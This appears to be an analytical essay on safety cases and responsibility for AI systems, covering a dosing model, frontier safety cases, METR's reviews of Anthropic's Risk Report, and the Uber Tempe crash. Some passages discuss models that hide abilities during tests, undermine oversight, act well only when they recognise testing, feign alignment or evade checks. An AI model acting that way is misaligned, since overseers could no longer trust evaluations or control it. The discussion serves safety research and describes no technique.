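At the ethical layer, a hospital would have to show that the patients who bear the risk of a wrong dose also share the benefit. Good average results would not show this, because the model could still do badly on a small group. Lists of legally protected characteristics are often too coarse to identify such groups. One technique in the paper, developed for classifiers, scores how common each sample is in the data, since unusual samples are more likely to get a wrong answer. Developers can then look for what the unusual samples share and collect more like them.

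At the system layer, the hospital studies how staff really work. Researchers who modelled drug infusions in intensive care found that nurses sometimes start a drug before there is a written prescription, because the doctor is dealing with an emergency and promises to write it later. If an AI tool required an electronic prescription first, it would enforce the official procedure and could delay urgent treatment.

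A more specific danger in the hazard analysis is a sudden change in the dose of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Such a change can send the pressure too low or too high, or disturb the heart's rhythm. The developers defined a large change as more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses. Clinicians had made such changes in 60 of 2,160 cases (3%), while the model recommended them in 756 (35%).

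At the model layer, the developers added this hazard to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_{\text{target}}-Q(s,a;\theta))^2\big]+\lambda_1\max(|Q(s,a;\theta)|-Q_{\text{thresh}},0)+\lambda_2\max(|V_{\text{change}}|-0.75,0)$$

Here Q(s,a;θ) is the model's estimate of how well a patient in state s will do after dose a. The first term makes the estimates more accurate, and the second discourages extreme ones. The third term, which is new, is zero while the change in dose, V, stays within 0.75, and grows with any excess. λ₂ sets how heavily the excess counts. The developers also gave the model the relative change in dose as an input. After retraining, it recommended large changes in 170 cases (8%).

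This is a real improvement, and the last term of the formula is traceable to a danger to patients. But the retrained model still recommends large changes almost three times as often as clinicians made them. The penalty also targets the same measure that improved, so the result shows that the training did what the developers wanted, but is much weaker evidence that patients would be safer. Some of the clinicians' 60 large changes were presumably good treatment, and a hospital would want to know whether the new model still recommends those. As a simple control at the system layer, ordinary software could hold each of the 170 large changes the model still recommends until a clinician confirms it.

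### When nobody knows the setting

Developers of a frontier model rarely know what systems it will end up in, so they can't point to a specific hazard like the vasopressor one. York's methods treat safety as a property of a system in a context, which makes them hard to apply when the context is unknown. The general-purpose branch therefore starts from what the model can do. It adapts building blocks that Clymer and colleagues proposed in *Safety Cases* (2024). For each dangerous capability, the developer argues either that the model is unable to cause an unacceptable outcome or that the risk is reduced by external controls, the model's own trustworthy behaviour, or oversight by other AI systems that the developer has reason to believe. A hospital that built its sepsis tool on a frontier model would write a purpose-specific argument and link it to the developer's general one.

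Habli and colleagues object that descriptions of capabilities often assume a context without stating it. For example, "able to help a non-expert build a biological weapon" assumes a non-expert with hostile intent and the necessary materials. They conclude that the model cannot produce this harm on its own, which usefully directs attention to controls outside the model. This reasoning works less well when the concern is the model's own behaviour, especially if it can act through software tools. They recognise this for behaviours such as hiding abilities during tests or undermining oversight, where they say developers should show with high confidence that the model does not behave this way in any context.

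Nobody has a reliable way to get that confidence. *Safety Cases* lists sixteen arguments a developer might use and rates each on how soon it could be ready, how strong it could be, and whether it would work for very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. The BIG paper makes the definitions and notation clearer but adds no new kind of evidence. Its own example is discouraging. When government testers in Britain and the US tried to get around the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, it could assist with potentially harmful requests. In a safety case, that result is a defeater. Habli and colleagues reply, fairly, that technical safeguards are only one of several controls, but the case then needs evidence for the others.

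The frontier branch is the least developed part of the structure, so the University of York's *The BIG Argument* page goes too far in claiming that the approach "enables and supports the safe deployment of frontier AI models". The paper says that research on such arguments is at an early stage and has not yet been independently scrutinised, and it calls for case studies on real systems. Its examples each illustrate a single layer and mostly come from earlier projects. A 2026 paper on frontier safety cases by Feakins, Habli and Morgan cites BIG as a basis for further work, but Habli is an author of both papers, so this is weak evidence of wider uptake.

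### The case for starting from established practice

McDermid and colleagues support the York group's confidence in older methods by pointing out that London's Docklands Light Railway has long run autonomously with a good safety record, helped by barriers that keep people off the track and signals that control the traffic. Cars on open roads lack that protection, and their goals are only partly stated. Someone asked to drive from York to London fills in many details without being told. On this account, engineers still need familiar practices, such as removing any single point whose failure would cause an accident, but they also need new methods for the decisions that people used to make.

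McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not specify how much evidence is enough, and that in 2024 engineers had used AMLAS more widely than SACE. They are sceptical of ranking systems by their "level" of autonomy. A car that shares control with a driver may be more dangerous than one with more autonomy, because it is hard to supervise a machine and take over from it.

Ryan's remarks in her 2024 University of York interview are more practical. As an assessor, she saw how much documentation even a low-risk system can need, and she wants any method she develops to be pragmatic, scalable and focused on the problems that matter most for safe deployment. She sees little point in a robust algorithm if nobody can ensure that it stays safe within a larger system, or if society finds it unacceptable. She mentions existential risk as part of a changing landscape, but warns that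 concentrating too much on "the sci-fi Matrix scenario" could distract from immediate problems such as biased or mistaken diagnoses and vehicle accidents.

The BIG argument fits Ryan's point about whole systems very well, but it is less clear whether it can scale. It adds an ethical argument and a system argument to the AMLAS work, and acknowledges how much evidence this requires. It also gives frontier risks more weight than Ryan did in the interview, calling work on dangerous capabilities "significant and essential" while objecting that such work neglects more immediate harms. Her 2025 paper on responsibility leaves frontier models out of scope.

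Her warning about priorities is reasonable for a hospital or a shipping company, but less useful to a company that trains frontier models. Such a company has to deal with both kinds of harm and may have little time between the first signs of a dangerous capability and its use.

### What frontier safety cases leave out

The most serious objection to applying these methods to AI is that a safety case assumes people understand the system, and nobody understands a frontier model that well. Bloomfield and Rushby already saw this problem in much smaller neural networks.

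In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point to a different weakness, in how people write frontier safety cases. An aircraft's safety case draws on decisions made throughout development, but frontier safety cases tend to start when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because nobody found it doing anything too dangerous. They give little attention to choices about training data, training methods or model design that could have removed a hazard earlier.

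Feakins and colleagues also point out that Clymer's group counts only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which leaves out psychological harm from a model that flatters its users. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once the expected damage passes that threshold, and who decides. They also want a named owner for the residual risk. Some of the diagrams have gaps too. In one, the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough.

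Their alternative covers two dangers: a model that deceptively appears to share its developers' aims, and a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, it sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. For example, developers cannot remove every fact relevant to weapons from the training data, so they train the model on human feedback to discourage harmful answers, then train it to reason about safety rules. Someone then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. This is more complete than a set of final tests. Oddly, though, the top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, so the case study keeps the narrow focus they criticise.

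They also don't solve the problem of extreme harms. They note that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to carry infinite severity, and suggest that the British test of "as low as reasonably practicable" eases the difficulty. I think the test makes it worse. It lets a developer refuse a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and no cost is grossly disproportionate if the harm is infinite. Even if each of eight billion lives is valued at a finite £2 million, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would justify spending £16 billion. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small, so the answer would depend on whose guess the developer used.

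The best reply to the objection about understanding is that engineers can often make a system safe without fully understanding one of its parts, which is the idea behind safety monitors. Habli and colleagues suggest applying "design for safety" to the way people use a frontier model, because it is so hard to apply to the model itself. I think this works for something like the sepsis tool, where a dose is a number and a limit is easy to enforce. It works much less well for a model that writes code across a company's systems, where harmful output is hard to recognise and the model might learn to avoid the checks. The safety case for such a model can still record what nobody understands, but that only helps if the company is prepared to hold the model back when the argument fails.

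### Who should judge the argument

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, worries instead that asking researchers to write a safety case harms their judgement, because it puts them in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He would rather they collected evidence about the risks, particularly because he doubts that companies could make a strong case for very capable models in time, or would stop if they couldn't.

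Feakins and colleagues reply that this is an old complaint about bad safety cases, which engineers call "paper safety". A good safety case, they say, gathers evidence of risk throughout development, so it already does what Greenblatt wants. Their reply has some merit. Clymer, for one, says that thinking about safety cases made him take rare failures more seriously. Anyone who argues that a model is safe because testing found no failures has to consider those too rare for the test to catch. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching it, but at 100 million conversations a day it would happen about 100 times a day.

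But industries with decades of experience have produced paper safety too. The BIG paper cites the review of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006, which highlighted this risk. It also concedes that there is no robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation, and that people mostly adopt them because they seem sensible. So the reply shows that people can avoid Greenblatt's problem, but not how often they would. As one remedy, Clymer's group suggested reviewing the safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them, but this doesn't settle whether one would help with a frontier model.

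Another remedy is to have outsiders judge the argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close to a safety case in form. Its section on misalignment, which covers models acting against their developers' intentions, has eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. One claim is that severe misalignment of a pervasive and unknown kind is "very unlikely". It rests on four supporting claims, each rated only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, these can support the stronger claim if they are reasonably independent. But they could also fail together, for instance if models behave well because they recognise when someone is testing them. Anthropic lists underestimating this awareness among the limitations.

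In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this section for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

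Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Still, readers have less reason to trust a review that the company could have stopped. The reviewers expected later work to have different terms.

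I read this as support for both sides. Greenblatt's worry looks justified, because the company was more confident in its argument than outsiders thought the evidence allowed. But a structured argument also lets reviewers accept a conclusion while rejecting some of the reasons for it. The reasons matter a great deal here, because an argument from limited capabilities gets weaker as models become more capable. METR's reviews of a separate risk, that AI could automate research and development, show how quickly such an argument can come into question. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on much greater access, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low,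 but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

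## Who is responsible when an AI system causes harm

Feakins and colleagues wanted frontier safety cases to name an owner for the residual risk. Ryan has worked on a wider version of this problem for single-purpose systems such as self-driving cars and diagnostic tools. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2025) propose that a safety case should include diagrams of who is responsible for what, from the clinics whose records become training data to the person who uses the finished product. Project managers already keep tables of who does a task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform. The group, which includes two members of York Law School, considers such tables too coarse for an AI system's long supply chain and for questions of legal liability.

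### Four meanings of "responsible"

People arguing about who is responsible for an accident may mean different things by "responsible". *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four meanings, adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and applies them to an imaginary accident. An uncrewed cargo ship loses its link to an operator on shore and switches to autonomous control. Salt has built up on its cameras, its collision-avoidance software fails to identify another vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die.

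*Role responsibility* covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as the shipowner's duty to maintain the cameras. *Causal responsibility* means being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome. The lost link, the dirty cameras and the software's failure would all meet this test.

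Someone who is *legally liable* can be punished or ordered to pay compensation. A criminal conviction usually requires a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the duty's scope.

In this framework, *moral responsibility* requires that the person was a cause of the outcome, could in practice have acted differently, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The operator on shore could not steer the ship after the link failed, so they are not morally responsible for failing to steer it. But they might be responsible for not alerting the other crew, if that was still possible.

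In the paper on safety cases, Ryan and colleagues take moral responsibility to mean being answerable for something, so that it is appropriate to ask the person to justify it. Whether the person deserves blame, praise or neither depends on the reasons they give. The researchers chose this meaning partly because good safety practice depends on a "just culture", in which staff can report mistakes and worries without fear of blame. They point out that some residual risk always remains, so an accident can happen even when the developers took every reasonable precaution.

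An AI system can have a task and can cause harm, but on this account it cannot be liable or answerable. No legal system treats it as a person, and Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot choose to act differently. Companies and regulators can be responsible in all four senses.

### Gaps, sinks and many hands

A responsibility gap arises when no person or organisation can properly be held responsible for what an AI system did. Ryan and colleagues argue that ML creates this problem because engineers cannot fully guarantee how a black-box component will behave and struggle to define exactly where it will operate. The developers may therefore seem to lack the control and foresight that moral responsibility requires.

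A liability sink is a person, usually the operator, who takes the blame for an AI system's failures without having had the means to prevent them. For example, a doctor might follow a wrong recommendation from a decision-support tool with no way to tell it was wrong. The doctor is also often the easiest person to sue. When none of the developers is clearly responsible, the operator can become a liability sink because people still look for someone to blame.

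The "problem of many hands", which the political scientist Dennis Thompson named in 1980, is that so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible. ML involves still more people, including those who collect data and those who write open-source tools. Other researchers have observed that developers can use the inevitability of bugs as an excuse. Ryan and colleagues doubt that this excuse will work for safety-critical systems, since most regulators require evidence that developers looked for bugs and reduced them. They concede that such evidence is much harder to produce for ML.

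### From planned roles to failures

The diagrams are built from one formula, "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", and specify the kind of responsibility. The actor is a human, an institution or an AI system. The occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. An asterisk marks occurrences that belong to an AI system. The diagrams also include resources, such as a database or a warning signal, and arrows show who uses them and who is subordinate to whom.

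*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, describes the procedure in more detail. The procedure needs a team that knows the system, such as clinicians, ML engineers, safety experts and lawyers.

1. The team lists the people, organisations and AI systems involved in operation, along with their tasks and resources. It then works back to the developers, suppliers and regulators behind them.
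2. It draws a first diagram of the planned roles.
3. It tests each task and resource against a list of guidewords, which are prompts for imagining failures. A task might be late, missing, insufficient, duplicated, given to the wrong person, or too much for the person who has it. Safety engineers have long used similar prompts for chemical plants.
4. It works out how each failure would affect safety, and adds or reassigns tasks to reduce the risk.
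5. It draws a second diagram, in which the failures replace the plans. A person who had a task may now be a cause, answerable or liable. An AI system can only be a cause. Someone who did their task properly may need no new label, even if the outcome was bad.

The same procedure can look forwards, as part of a safety case, or backwards, after an accident.

### The crash in Tempe

The backward-looking example is the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had converted to drive itself hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

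The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched several times between labelling her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to pause for one second at this point, without alerting the safety driver, to avoid violent braking on false alarms. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

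Uber was relying on the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors.

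Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars, and it switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was controlling the car. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The main entries in the two diagrams from 2025 are as follows.

| Actor | Planned role | What happened | Responsibility |
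|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Warn of a collision | Late warning | Causal |
| Safety driver | Watch for collisions and intervene | Insufficient monitoring, late intervention | Answerable; criminally liable for endangerment |
| Uber's test division | Analyse risks, monitor drivers, maintain a just safety culture | Insufficient risk analysis and monitoring | Answerable |
| Herzberg | Follow the rules of the road, like other road users | Crossed away from a crosswalk | Causal |

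The second diagram connects these failures. Weak risk analysis gave the software's developers poor safety requirements, the software warned too late, and more of the risk fell on the driver.

The two versions treat Uber differently because the meaning of moral responsibility changed. In the 2023 version, where the term still concerned praise and blame, Ryan and colleagues marked Uber as only a cause of its poor risk analysis, because staff had been under so much pressure to deliver that the failure was arguably not voluntary. In the 2025 version, Uber is answerable, and the pressure is a reason that individuals might give in reply. The later version is better, because a company should not escape questions about its safety work by citing pressure it put on its own staff.

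Other entries are less convincing. Uber appears as a single institution because the accident report names nobody inside it, so the diagram shows the problem of many hands but does not reduce it. The paper shows the federal road safety agency as the regulator, but the NTSB's statement of cause named Arizona's transport department. The paper also says that Herzberg would have been answerable if she had survived, which seems to confuse whether it is appropriate to ask someone for reasons with whether it is still possible.

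Several parties failed, but only the driver was held criminally liable. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Porter and colleagues call this a real-world liability sink, though they accept that she was negligent. She could probably have prevented the death by watching the road, so it isn't a pure case, but Uber should also have managed the risk that she would be distracted. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, and found that Uber had not adequately recognised the danger.

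### A diabetes tool and its missing data

Working with a doctor in Bradford, the York group is developing a tool that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high or low risk of a related condition, such as a heart attack, in the next six months. The tool gives the clinician a second opinion but does not recommend treatment. A false "low" could leave a dangerous condition untreated, and a false "high" could lead to drugs the patient does not need.

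The training data comes from real health records in Bradford. Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety*, describe a data set with more than 42,000 rows and 14,000 kinds of entry. They kept only the 20 most useful kinds. Typically, more than half the values for each kind of entry were missing. They used a further ML model to estimate each missing value from the data that was present, a method called imputation.

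They also applied guidewords to the data, starting with body mass index, the strongest predictor in their model of high blood pressure. "Part of" led them to consider patients with no recorded index, whose imputed values could bias the predictions. "No" led them to consider the possibility that a whole ethnic group was missing from the data, which imputation cannot fix. One suggested safeguard was to show the clinician similar patients from the training data, but this could breach those patients' confidentiality.

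In 2025 Ryan and colleagues examined records that included the patient's level of deprivation. Records from less deprived patients outnumbered those from more deprived patients by 20 to 1. About 15% of values were missing for the more deprived patients, compared with about 5% for the less deprived. (These shares are far below the 2023 figure, presumably because the team measured a different selection of data.) The tool may therefore make more mistakes about people in deprived areas, who may already find it harder to get healthcare.

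It is hard to say who is responsible for this. Clinic staff kept the records to treat patients, so nobody had the job of collecting data to train an AI system. Each missed entry also makes almost no difference on its own. Ryan and colleagues think it could still be reasonable to ask clinicians about their record-keeping, if the answers would help improve it.

They remedy this by adding a task, "compensation for bias", and assigning it to the AI developer, who has the skills for imputation. In the second diagram, the developer does only part of this task. The developer is therefore answerable for insufficient training and assurance of the tool, but may have a good justification, such as having reduced the bias as far as possible and disclosed the rest. The tool then gives the opposite of the correct prediction, and the clinician becomes answerable for the wrong treatment and possibly liable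 for it.

The new task deals with only half of the problem, because imputation can fill gaps in deprived patients' records but does not add patients. If the 20 to 1 ratio held across 42,000 rows, only about 2,000 would come from more deprived patients. A model that learned mostly from less deprived patients might also fill the gaps with values typical of that group. The team had already used imputation in 2023, so the example is better evidence that a diagram can assign a task clearly than that it can reveal one nobody had thought of.

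The authors acknowledge that the clinician is still a liability sink at the end of the process. They argue that the diagram at least shows clinicians where the risk comes from and gives them grounds to question a prediction about a deprived patient. But this knowledge could also count against clinicians, because someone who knows that a tool is unreliable for certain patients can foresee the harm, and foresight is one of the conditions for moral responsibility. The 2023 version also acknowledged that it relied on the clinician to catch so many of the tool's possible mistakes that the tool might add to their burden.

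Porter and colleagues cite a healthcare study that suggests a simpler remedy: until product liability law changes, hospitals should use only AI tools that present information and make no direct recommendations. The diabetes tool would be a borderline case, because a label of "high risk" is close to a recommendation.

### What a safety case could do in court

Ryan and colleagues argue that a safety case also has a legal use. Before an accident, it records who must control each risk. Afterwards, a court can use it to examine how the risk arose and where the controls failed. In a complex negligence case, the court may compare what people did with industry standards, expert evidence and published guidance, any of which could decide the claim.

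Someone who assessed the risks carefully and followed good practice can argue that they took reasonable care. This helps against claims based on fault, but much less against strict liability, where the claimant does not have to prove fault. Even in negligence claims the protection is uncertain, because good practice for ML is not settled. The paper cites a catalogue of more than 400 AI standards but reports little consensus on how to develop safe ML.

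A frank safety case could also help the claimant, since a list of known weaknesses is evidence of what the company knew. This is in tension with a just culture. US law addresses the problem for accident investigations by barring NTSB reports from civil claims for damages, but according to the paper, a company's safety case has no such protection. If engineers expect lawyers to read their diagrams, they may be less willing to write "insufficient" next to a colleague's task.

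The Tempe crash could have tested some of these questions in court, but Uber settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues call this a missed opportunity. A settlement sets no precedent and spares the company's operations the close examination of a trial. Even a trial might not have focused on the AI. Porter and colleagues note that in their shipping accident a claimant might pursue whoever made or maintained the cameras, because tracing the software's failure to a person or company would be much harder.

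Ryan and colleagues discuss the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to make civil claims easier, and cite legal criticism that it did not solve the problem of proving causation. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, after their paper appeared. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is now more important. It imposes strict liability for defective products and explicitly includes software. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the product was probably defective or that the defect probably caused the harm, the court must presume that point unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes claims easier for injured people, but engineers cannot use it to work out who should have done what.

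### Whether the gaps are worth closing

The philosophers Munch, Mainz and Bjerring argued in 2023 that responsibility gaps can be good, because they can spare individuals from unfair blame and because handing a decision to an AI system can relieve people of the burden of making it. Ryan and colleagues reply that they want to clarify responsibility to protect people from unfair blame and to learn from mistakes, not to punish anyone.

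The reply works well for answerability. If nobody has to explain why Uber's software paused for a second before acting, other developers may repeat the mistake, and asking for an explanation need not ruin anyone. The reply works less well for liability, where closing a gap means somebody has to pay. It also doesn't directly address the burden of decisions, though the diabetes example suggests an answer, since the clinician still has to decide and now has to judge the tool as well.

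The method has had little testing. Ryan and colleagues report positive feedback from experts, but no formal study with safety practitioners and no trial on a real system's safety case. They drew the Tempe diagrams using the accident report, and the failures in the diabetes diagrams are hypothetical. They suggest checking, after an incident, whether the diabetes diagrams had identified the right problems.

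They also have no firm criteria for when an actor is answerable and when it is only a cause, and no way to show that one cause mattered more than another. Two competent teams could therefore draw different diagrams of the same system. A useful first test would be to have several teams diagram the same system, which could be done without waiting for an accident.
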